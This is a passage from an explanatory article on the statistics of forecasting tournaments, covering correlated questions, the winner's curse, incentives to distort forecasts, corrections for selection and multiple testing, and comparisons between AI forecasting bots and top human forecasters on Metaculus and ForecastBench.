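An average over m independent questions has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions,

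m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 20/10.5, or about two.

| Questions asked | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of questions never exceeds 1/r, however many an organiser adds. Even a correlation of 0.01 caps the record at the equivalent of 100 independent questions. In MacKay's example, the forecaster who is 10 points off would then keep roughly a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities, no matter how many more questions resolved.

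Real questions are rarely all equally correlated, but tend to come in clusters. For example, one new AI model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, which links the questions about those benchmarks. If 100 questions form 20 unrelated clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster, they provide about as much information as 33 independent questions. Adding a new cluster then helps much more than adding questions to an existing one.

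The correlation that matters is between the scores, which can differ from the correlation between the events. Suppose two events tend to happen together, and a forecaster's probability is too high for one and too low for the other. Compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, this forecaster will tend to have good luck on one question offset by bad luck on the other. A forecaster whose probabilities are too high for both will tend to be lucky on both questions or unlucky on both.

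In the extreme case where every event is a copy of the first, later events add no information. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no contest rule can therefore guarantee finding the most accurate forecaster in this case, however many events the contest includes.

### Why the winner is often not among the most accurate

Luck matters more when hundreds of people compete, because there are more people who could get lucky and win. Aldous models this with a tournament of 100 questions, ten each with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A contestant with an error of 10 percentage points gives a forecast that is randomly either 10 points too high or 10 points too low on each question.

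When two contestants compete, the more accurate one usually wins. A contestant with an error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 about 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 about 92% of the time. Yet in a field of 300 contestants with errors from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

A simpler case shows why someone in the middle has the advantage. Let all 100 events have an even chance, so that perfect knowledge scores 0.25. A contestant with an error of e expects an average of 0.25 + e², and luck gives that average a standard deviation of e/10. If a contestant's luck is 2.5 standard deviations better than average, the score is

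0.25 + e² − 0.25e.

This is lowest at an error of 12.5 points, where it equals 0.234. About one person in 160 is that lucky, so a field of 300 should contain about two. The same luck would barely help a contestant with an error of 1 point, because their score hardly varies. At an error of 30 points, the penalty is too large for even this much luck to overcome. If errors are spread evenly from 0 to 30 points across the field, a contestant with an error of 12.5 points has about the 125th smallest error.

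This calculation also explains why accuracy helps again when even the best contestants are 15 points off. When the error is above 12.5 points, reducing it improves the score even for someone this lucky. Adding questions has a similar effect. Over 1,000 questions, the most favourable error for the same luck falls to about 4 points, which ranks around 40th.

Aldous contrasts this with sport, where an error usually hurts and rarely helps. A forecaster who says 60% instead of 50% on an even bet is equally likely to improve their score by 0.09 or worsen it by 0.11, so the average penalty is only 0.01.

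His result holds under some changes to the model. The effect is stronger when each contestant's errors vary in size, and the top ten finishers show much the same pattern as the winner. But the result depends heavily on contestants making unrelated errors. When every contestant overestimates, the most accurate one has a comparatively large chance of winning. With 100 even bets, if everybody errs in the same direction on each question, they all have good or bad luck together, and the most accurate contestant wins when the luck is bad, which is half the time.

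Real contestants probably share many errors, so real winners should be more accurate than those in the main simulation. Aldous's model also depends on some contestants being very close to the true probabilities, and nobody can check how close the best forecasters of wars and elections come. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the truth.

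Even in the model, the winner is a good forecaster. An error of 12.5 points adds a penalty of 0.016 per question, about half the field's average of 0.03. *Gambling under unknown probabilities* finds something similar when it models choosing the best-looking item from a noisy list. When the measurement errors are small, the loss from choosing wrongly grows only with their square, because an item usually has to be nearly as good as the best one to overtake it by chance.

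### The winner's curse

The winner's curse arises because a measured score is skill plus luck. Luck averages zero over all contestants, but good luck makes a person more likely to win, so the winner's luck is positive on average.

Suppose 300 contestants are equally skilled, and their relative scores are reversed in sign so that higher is better. The highest of 300 independent normal draws is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears better than average by 2.9s/√n, although the true difference is zero. Here s is the standard deviation of a contestant's relative score on one question, and n is the number of resolved questions. If s is 0.1, the apparent lead is 0.029 after 100 questions and 0.014 after 400.

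If the contestants differ in skill, with a standard deviation of t, the spread of their measured scores is √(t² + s²/n), and the winner's lead is about 2.9 times that. When skill and luck both follow a normal distribution, luck makes up on average a fraction

(s²/n)/(t² + s²/n)

of the lead. The table uses s = 0.1 and t = 0.01.

| Questions | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's true lead | Share of the lead that is luck |
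|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 6% |

As more questions resolve, the winning score becomes less impressive, but the winner tends to be a more skilled forecaster. Winning depends mostly on luck with 25 questions and mostly on skill with 1,600. Comparing winners' scores across two contests could easily mislead, because the contest with fewer questions tends to produce the more impressive score.

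The number of contestants matters much less than the number of questions. Increasing the field from 300 people to 3,000 raises the winner's expected score only from 2.9 to about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

### Prizes for the top places

The calculations so far assume that forecasters report what they believe. A prize for the top places gives them a reason not to, because winning depends on outscoring the others.

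Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% but worsens her expected Brier score.

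Some winners have described doing this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The winner of a 2022 contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, divided the probability that a set of predictions was accurate by the number of competitors likely to make similar ones. He therefore preferred a plausible set that few others would submit to the most probable set.

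Sempere and Lawsen simulate tournaments to measure how much a forecaster gains by distorting answers. In a tournament with 30 other players and five questions about numerical quantities, a forecaster who knows the true distributions and reports them honestly finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raises this to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single answer falls sharply once a tournament has more than about ten questions.

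Sempere and Lawsen also simulate ten yes-or-no questions with 35 players. Some skilled players randomly answer 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%, and this group does best at reaching the top five. Unskilled players who get lucky come next, followed by skilled players who exaggerate every answer slightly. Honest skilled players come last. These rankings depend on the chosen mix of players, but they show that a short contest can favour luck and exaggeration over honest, skilled forecasting.

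Bold forecasts are more likely to win when questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine that somebody secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, which land heads two-thirds and one-third of the time. Everyone then forecasts a long series of flips of the chosen coin. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance each time and averages a log score of −0.69. A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages −0.64 if the coin favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails. The gambler's expected score is worse, but he has about an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If a second gambler always gives heads a one-third chance, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win.

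Even a million of these flips give no more information than nine independent questions, because any two of them have a correlation of one in nine. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a bet on one election or one pandemic can't decide the result.

### Caution from the leader

Contestants can also gain by being too cautious. MacKay was leading his department's tournament with a few matches to go, and the head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He then realised that these almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which his rival had been copying all along. After the department switched to log scores, some players put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished with scores of minus infinity.

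*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the incentive for caution can persist however many questions there are. In its example, each event has a true probability of either 10% or 90%. One contestant knows which, and everyone else says 50%. With 32 or more questions, she does better to say 70% when she knows the probability is 90%. She gives up some accuracy, but her score varies less, so the others are less likely to outscore her.

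Misreporting barely raises her chance of winning. With 32 questions, if she reports honestly, she loses to the 50% forecasters only when at least ten events go against her, which happens about 0.08% of the time. Saying 70% lowers her chance of losing to less than 0.001%, but it gives the organisers forecasts that are 20 points off on every question. A contest can therefore identify the best forecaster very reliably and still collect poor forecasts from her.

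Monroe and colleagues also find that the usual rule works well under some conditions. Two rivals of similar skill will report almost honestly if each is uncertain enough about the events and the other's forecasts. They expect exaggeration to return in a larger group of good forecasters, since each person has to beat whoever else does best. They recommend showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that fewer know they are far ahead or far behind.

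### Can a contest reward honesty?

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can always make honesty the uniquely best strategy unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Their solution is a lottery in which each person's chance of winning depends on the relative score. With N contestants, a contestant's chance on one question is

1/N + (1/N)(own score − average score of the others),

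where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Because the Brier score is proper, honesty gives a contestant the best chance. With several questions, the lottery uses each contestant's average chance over all of them.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports her belief honestly and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty improves her chance, but only by 1.1 percentage points, and almost anyone can win the prize. In a field of 300, no forecaster's chance can exceed 2 in 300, however accurate they are.

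Witkowski and colleagues propose favouring accuracy more strongly by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. This method guarantees honest forecasts only if contestants also treat the questions as independent.

Telling skill from luck can take a very large number of questions when the prize is decided by lotteries. In MacKay's example, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has only a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery against one who is 10 percentage points off. Over 400 questions, she would win the prize about 58% of the time, whereas adding up the scores would choose her about 98% of the time. The lotteries would need about 40,000 questions to do as well. This comparison assumes that both forecasters are honest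 under either rule, which adding up the scores doesn't ensure. But in a contest of ordinary length, the lotteries are much less accurate at picking the better forecaster.

Sempere and Lawsen also favour lottery prizes for short tournaments and discuss how many tickets a good score should earn. People have little reason to work on their forecasts if accuracy earns few extra tickets, but the incentive to gamble returns if it earns too many. They also recommend awarding prizes over much larger sets of questions, which reduces both the influence of luck and the benefit of distorting forecasts.

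Neither remedy changes what a forecaster gains from a reputation for winning. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, because that reputation can be worth more than the prize. Someone who enters many contests risks little by gambling in each, since they can publicise the one they won and leave out the rest.

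## How can a statistical test allow for selection?

The simplest test of skill compares two forecasters who answered the same questions. If one says a and the other says b, their Brier scores on a question differ by

(X − a)² − (X − b)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X),

where X is again the outcome, 1 or 0. As MacKay shows, luck gives this difference a variance of 4p(1 − p)(a − b)², where p is the true probability. Nobody knows p, but 4p(1 − p) never exceeds 1. If the two people's forecasts typically differ by d, the standard deviation of their average difference over n independent questions is therefore at most d/√n.

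When forecasts typically differ by 0.1, this limit is 0.01 over 100 questions. MacKay takes a gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, as strong evidence that the two forecasters differ in skill. A smaller gap doesn't show that they are equally good. In MacKay's example of even bets, one forecaster knows every true probability and the other is 10 percentage points off. The better forecaster would win by more than 0.02 in 16% of cases.

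The test is too easy to pass when questions are linked. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes a rough correction that weights each of N logically related questions by log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5, and 64 questions about who will win one basketball championship count as about six. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 within the group of three and about 0.16 within the group of 64. When Metaculus applied these weights to a tournament in September 2024, one bot rose from 13th place to 6th, partly because three of its worst forecasts were all about geomagnetic storms. Anyone who sets weights after seeing such effects can favour a forecaster, so Metaculus planned to fix each question's weight when it opened.

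MacKay's threshold also fails if somebody chose the forecaster or the questions because of their scores. Suppose 100 forecasters are exactly as good as some benchmark. About two of them will beat it by more than two standard deviations, and if their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. Picking one forecaster's best category out of five raises the chance of a false alarm from 2% to 11%. Keeping only the forecaster's best 50 of 100 questions makes a false alarm almost certain, because a forecaster with no edge will then typically appear ahead by more than nine standard errors.

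### Repeating the selection without the skill

One way to allow for selection is to find out how good the selected result would look if nobody had any skill. The analyst writes down the rule that picked the winner, generates results by chance alone, applies the same rule to them and records the winning score. The analyst repeats this several thousand times. The share of winning scores that match or beat the real one is the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this good.

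Some cases are simple enough to work out by hand. If someone makes eight calls at even odds, the probability of getting all eight right by luck is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. If 100 people each guess independently, the probability that at least one of them gets all eight right is

1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰ = 32%.

If each of the 100 people makes eight calls in each of five categories, there are 500 chances of a perfect set, and the probability of at least one rises to 86%. That probability also depends on the odds of each call. Someone who backs eight favourites, each with an 80% chance of winning, will get all eight right 17% of the time.

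A record of eight out of eight is stronger evidence when it wasn't selected from many records. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots, each pair running the same AI model with ordinary and with extra reasoning. The bot with extra reasoning won in all eight pairs. These were all the pairs, so no selection took place. But the pairs answered the same questions, so the eight results weren't independent, and the probability of eight wins by chance is probably higher than the 0.4% expected for independent, even-odds comparisons.

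For probability forecasts, an analyst can keep everyone's forecasts and redraw the outcomes, treating the crowd's probabilities as the true ones. Departing from the crowd then loses points on average, so only luck can put anyone ahead. This method preserves the forecasters' tendency to agree with one another. The analyst needs everyone's forecasts, including those of people who did badly, and has to redraw linked outcomes together. The method also assumes that the crowd's probabilities are roughly right.

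The hardest part is often writing down the selection rule, because it has to cover what the analyst would have done if the results had been different. A journalist who praises an election forecaster might just as readily have praised an economic forecaster. If so, the simulation should include both categories.

### When nobody knows how many forecasts there were

Selection is hardest to correct for when the failed attempts are unseen. In that case, an analyst can calculate how many unseen attempts would make the result unremarkable. The chance that at least one person gets eight out of eight calls right by luck reaches 5% with about 13 people and 50% with about 177.

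A record of correct calls is much weaker evidence of skill if the forecaster may have hidden some calls. Someone who makes ten calls by coin flip and shows only the right ones will show at least eight 5.5% of the time, so two unreported forecasts are enough to raise the p-value of eight correct calls above the usual 5% threshold.

Medical and psychological researchers have a similar problem with unpublished studies. In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed calculating how many unpublished studies with an average effect of zero it would take to cancel out a published finding. This method overstates the strength of the finding if people leave studies unpublished because the results were disappointing. With forecasts, it is safer to count the missing ones as failures. If a website shows that someone made 12 calls but only eight correct ones are visible, the cautious score is eight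 out of 12. Luck alone would do at least that well 19% of the time.

If nobody can put a limit on the missing forecasts, no formula can correct the old record for selection. The forecaster then has to answer new questions that someone else chooses and records.

A trading record can sometimes support a firmer conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. If every bet is fair and the trader adds no money, the chance of ever getting from $35 to $1.94 million is at most 35/1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000, however the trader places the bets. Luck is therefore a good explanation only if tens of thousands of accounts gambled as aggressively. The return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history,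 but the rank doesn't show how many accounts tried and went broke. The trader's advantage might also have come from something other than better probabilities, such as reacting to news faster, though Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats profits like these as a sign that AI now beats the best human forecasters.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

When an analyst has a p-value for every forecaster, standard methods can adjust for having run many tests. Sture Holm's 1979 method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests and a 5% error rate, the smallest has to be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%, however the results are related. Among 100 forecasters, eight correct calls out of eight are not enough, since the p-value of 0.0039 is above 0.0005, and a forecaster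 would need 11 out of 11.

The method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 is more lenient. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/100, then accepts the people with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false claims among those accepted to 5% if the results are independent or positively related in a certain way. Suppose eight of the 100 people got all eight calls right. The cut-off for the eighth smallest p-value is 0.004, so the method accepts all eight people, while Holm's still accepts nobody. Luck alone would produce fewer than one such person on average, so it's reasonable to conclude that most of the eight have some skill.

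Both methods require knowing how many tests were run, including any that went unreported. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked bot makers how their bots worked and checked 33 features for a link with performance. Four had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and none remained significant after the correction. A bot maker who had seen only those four results might have rebuilt a bot around those features.

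### Testing the best score directly

Holm's method is too strict when the forecasters resemble one another, because it counts 100 near-copies of one bot as 100 separate chances to get lucky. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), the economist Halbert White proposed testing the best score directly.

The analyst first calculates how far each forecaster beat a benchmark on each question and averages these advantages. The analyst then draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and uses the same draw for every forecaster. Subtracting each forecaster's original average from the new one puts everyone level with the benchmark, so that only noise remains. The analyst records the highest result and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these highest results that match or exceed the real winner's advantage. Forecasters who make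 nearly identical forecasts get similar results in every draw, so they add little to the correction.

White's test needs everyone's score on every question, including the scores of people who dropped out. It assumes that the questions are independent, or that the analyst redraws linked questions as a group. It also needs enough questions, because redrawing only reuses the scores already observed. If a forecaster has five scores and all are positive, every redrawn average will be positive too. When Metaculus redrew questions for a single bot whose weighted question count was five, the 95% interval for its average score was −4 to 10, while a conventional t-test gave −115 to 130.

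Very poor forecasters can also make it harder for White's test to detect a good one. The test treats them as equal to the benchmark, so erratic ones add large lucky scores to the simulation. Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) divides each average by its standard error and stops treating clearly poor forecasters as equal to the benchmark. With 100 questions, a forecaster counts as clearly poor if they are more than about 1.75 standard errors behind it.

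Mutual-fund researchers have taken these ideas furthest, because they have thousands of funds and decades of monthly returns. In a 2010 study, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French simulated a world in which no fund manager had any skill and compared the results with real ones, from the worst funds to the best. They found that few managers were good enough to cover their costs. In the same year, Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers estimated how many funds were skilled. The p-values of funds with no skill should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the researchers used the number of high p-values to estimate roughly how many such funds there were, and then how many should look good by luck. Of 2,076 American funds, they classed 75% as having no skill after costs, 24% as worse than that and 0.6% as skilled.

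Angie Andrikogiannopoulou and Filippos Papakonstantinou later showed that this method misses a lot of skill when returns are noisy. In their simulations, it classed 65% of funds that truly gained or lost 2% a year as neither skilled nor unskilled. Short forecasting records are noisy too, so a test may find no skilled forecasters because too few questions have resolved.

### Choosing on some questions, scoring on others

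A simpler approach is to choose the forecaster on one set of questions and judge them on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is a fair estimate however the analyst made the choice. The analyst doesn't need to know how many candidates there were or write down the selection rule.

Holding back questions leaves fewer for the final score. If half of a 100-question record is held back, the chance error in that score is about 40% larger than it would be on the whole record. The outcomes in the two sets also mustn't share causes, or a forecaster who guessed the right election winner could gain from it in both. The analyst can use the second set only once, because trying ten ways of dividing the questions and reporting the best one reintroduces selection.

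When there are too few questions to divide, an analyst can correct the winner's score instead. *Inference on Winners* (2024), by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, presents a method that accounts for the fact that the winner's score must have beaten the runner-up's. It estimates the winner's true skill as the level at which the observed score would be typical of scores that beat the runner-up's. This estimate is only 0.3 standard errors below the observed score if the winner leads by one standard error, but 3.3 standard errors below it if the lead is 0.2.

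Such a large correction isn't very informative, and the intervals around it can be extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine it with a second interval, wide enough to cover every candidate's true skill at once, which limits how far the estimate can fall. Their method requires every candidate's scores and the correlations between them. It also assumes that the average scores are roughly normally distributed, so it can't be used on a record of eight yes-or-no calls.

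### Testing while the questions resolve

Tournament questions resolve over months, and people look at the leaderboard along the way. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, running it after every tenth question up to 100 and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to about 19%.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas, 2024) describes tests that stay valid however often anyone checks the results. They use an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a forecaster will do well, at odds that would be fair if the forecaster had no skill. In that case, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An observer can therefore stop as soon as it reaches $20 and claim skill with at most a 5% risk of error.

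Suppose the gambler stakes half of the money on each of eight calls at even odds. If all eight are right, the $1 grows to 1.5⁸, or about $25.60, which is more than the $20 needed. A wrong ninth call would cut it to $12.80, and two right calls after that would raise it to $28.80. If someone picked this forecaster out of 100, the gambler would need $2,000 instead, which takes 19 right calls in a row.

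Choe and Ramdas assume only that each bet is fair given everything known when the gambler places it, so the questions need not be independent. Their main results apply to scores with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, and they give other methods for the log score. The approach suits a daily series, such as rain forecasts, better than a tournament with 100 questions open at once, where one piece of news can settle several questions that were forecast weeks earlier.

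No sequential test can help if the order in which questions resolve depends on their outcomes. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance of resolving yes. After a year, about two will have resolved, and both must have resolved yes, because a question can't resolve no until the ten years are over. A forecaster who correctly said 20% scores 0.64 on each, while one who wrongly said 50% gets a better score of 0.25. Metaculus avoided this problem in its analysis by leaving out questions that resolved early.

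How AI systems rank against human forecasters can depend heavily on the date. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did in April. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, dismissed the March result as noise. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The April drop was therefore no better a guide to the trend than the March lead.

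### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run the most careful series of comparisons between AI systems and good human forecasters. It pays ten people with excellent records on its site, whom it calls Pros, to answer about 100 questions a season, and compares their combined forecast with that of a team of bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pros' probability). A negative average means that the Pros did better. Metaculus gives these results for the first five comparisons:

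| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Metaculus chooses the bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer. It originally planned to rank the bots on those questions and then pick the combination of top bots with the most accurate median forecast. Since early 2025 it has taken the ten bots with the highest total scores. In spring 2026, choosing the team on all 297 questions would have replaced two members with cassi and jonahSingerbot. Both did well on the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, so the team would have been chosen partly for its results on the questions used to compare it with the Pros.

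Even this design leaves some link between the two sets of questions. Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from each week's bot questions, so both sets covered the same news, and a team that guessed right about one big event could have benefited on both.

The Pros won three of the first four seasons by a statistically significant margin. If all four count as one family of tests, only the two wins from 2025 remain significant under Holm's method, because the interval for the first season barely excludes zero. Combining the four seasons is more informative. An average that gives more weight to seasons with narrower intervals puts the bot team at about −15, give or take 5, and the differences between the seasons are no larger than chance would produce. The jump to −1.25 in spring 2026 is about four standard errors, much too large for luck alone, though the mix of questions had also changed.

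The spring result also shows how the choice of test can decide the winner. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, and a test that counted only wins would give them a significant victory (p ≈ 0.01). On the average score, p ≈ 0.5, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus had committed to testing the average score in 2024, so it couldn't choose between the two afterwards. The average is also the better choice, since counting wins ignores the margins.

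Metaculus warns that the spring result isn't a tie. But the interval, which runs from a Pro lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2, rules out a large advantage for either side on this kind of question.

The newest comparison, in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is even closer, with the bot team at −0.26 (p = 0.935). The change since spring is well within chance. Metaculus's spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided and has to be doubled for comparison. In Wilson's individual rankings, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Individual ranks depend more on luck than the team result does, because they involve many more comparisons.

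### Did any of 527 forecasters beat the market?

ForecastBench compares far more systems than Metaculus, so selection is a bigger problem there. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and most entrants can see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) redrew each entry's resolved questions 2,000 times to test whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

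Two entries stood out before the correction. A system by the startup Cassi AI had an average Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better, with a p-value of 0.017. Some 90 entries might be about as good as the market, and Dominus calculates that about two of them should look this good by luck.

The test is stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. He writes that nobody beat the price they were shown, but the scores use the market price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. On the questions where both prices are known, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. A forecaster could therefore have beaten the price they were shown but not the later one.

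The result also depends on correcting for wins and losses separately, as Dominus does. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off loosens as the number of discoveries grows. With a single correction for both directions, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the cut-off to about 0.04, and Cassi and the superforecasters would probably have passed. Separate corrections make more sense, because finding many bad forecasters is no evidence that the top two are good.

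Dominus argues that neither the superforecasters nor Cassi needs the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks before his analysis. This is a good reason to exempt the superforecasters, whom researchers chose for their earlier records before they answered any of these questions, but not Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in July because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus's test largely reuses the results behind that ranking. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the institute's announcement.

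The institute itself claims only that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three others. P-values this high can mean that the forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to tell them apart, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

This test is also unpaired, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions. The comparison therefore relies on an adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

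### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

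AI results had also improved over earlier cups. The British startup Mantic came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth in the following cup, and Preseen came third in spring 2026. If nothing had changed, four results would improve steadily one time in 24. But these are the best AI results of each season, and the best result tends to improve as more bots enter, even if no single bot gets better.

Three bots in the top five are better evidence than one winner. If bots made up a tenth of the serious entrants and were no better than the people, they would take at least three of the top five places less than 1% of the time. If they made up a third, this would happen 21% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many bots entered and how many of the human entrants were serious.

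Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only competition on Metaculus in September. That would be good independent evidence of its skill if the two contests used different questions, but in 2024 Metaculus put all of its cup questions into the bot tournament as well.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup. Metaculus's team comparisons support the claim that AI equals top humans on questions that resolve within a few months, but don't yet support the claim that it beats them. In the same summer that an AI won the cup, four Pros finished ahead of every bot on the questions they shared.

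## How is lasting skill estimated from a short record, and does it persist?

A significance test shows whether luck alone could explain a good record. Someone deciding whom to believe also needs to know how skilled the forecaster probably is. After a few dozen questions, the best estimate of that skill depends on the other contestants' scores as well as the forecaster's own.

### Reliability and shrinkage

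As in the winner's curse calculation, t is the standard deviation of true skill, s that of one contestant's relative scores (higher is better), and n the number of resolved questions. If the questions are independent, the reliability of an average score is

R = t²/(t² + s²/n).

R is the share of the variation between contestants' scores that comes from skill. If skill and luck both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a contestant's skill is the group average plus R times the difference between their score and that average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every score toward the average.

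The table applies it to a forecaster with a measured lead of 0.03 over the average contestant, using t = 0.01 and s = 0.1.

| Resolved questions | Reliability | Estimated true lead | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 98% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.024 | over 99.9% |

After 20 questions, five-sixths of the lead is probably luck. The forecaster still has a 71% chance of being better than average, but that is a weak basis for following their advice.

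Shrinkage also corrects for the winner's curse. Contestants with a measured lead of 0.03 after 20 questions have an average true lead of 0.005, whether or not one of them came first. A reader who has shrunk the winner's score doesn't need to correct it again for the number of contestants.

### Estimating the spread of skill

An analyst has to estimate t from everyone's scores. The variance of the contestants' average scores should be about t² + s²/n. The analyst measures s from how much each person's scores vary between questions, then subtracts s²/n from the variance of the averages to get t². Suppose 300 people answer 100 questions, their averages have a variance of 0.0002, and s is 0.1. Luck then accounts for 0.01/100 = 0.0001 of the variance. The remaining 0.0001 is t², so t is 0.01.

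This subtraction needs many contestants. With 20 questions, luck contributes 0.0005 to the variance and skill contributes 0.0001. With 300 contestants, the standard error of the skill variance estimate is about 0.00005, which is just good enough to be useful. With 30, it is 0.00016, larger than the skill variance itself. The estimate can come out negative, and analysts then usually set t to zero and treat everyone as equally skilled.

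Linked questions cause a worse error. Suppose a contestant's scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1 because the questions share causes. A hundred questions then give about as much information as nine independent ones, and luck spreads the contestants much further apart than it would if the questions were independent. An analyst who assumes independence will mistake the extra spread for skill and calculate a reliability of 0.92 when the true figure is 0.08.

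True skill may also not be normally distributed. Suppose 2% of contestants have a true lead of 0.05 and everyone else is equally skilled. After 100 questions, someone who measures 0.05 ahead of the ordinary contestants almost certainly belongs to the 2%, but the formula would shrink the lead to 0.017. Someone who measures 0.02 ahead has almost certainly been lucky, but the formula would still estimate their lead at 0.007. An analyst can estimate the shape of the distribution from the data if there are thousands of contestants, but has to assume a shape if there are only a few dozen.

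Another way to measure reliability is to split each person's questions into two random halves and correlate the scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein did this for 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone and had 43 usable questions on average, and found a correlation of 0.74. By the formula above, s was roughly 2.7 times t in this group, compared with ten times in the table, and scores on all 43 questions would have a reliability of about 0.85.

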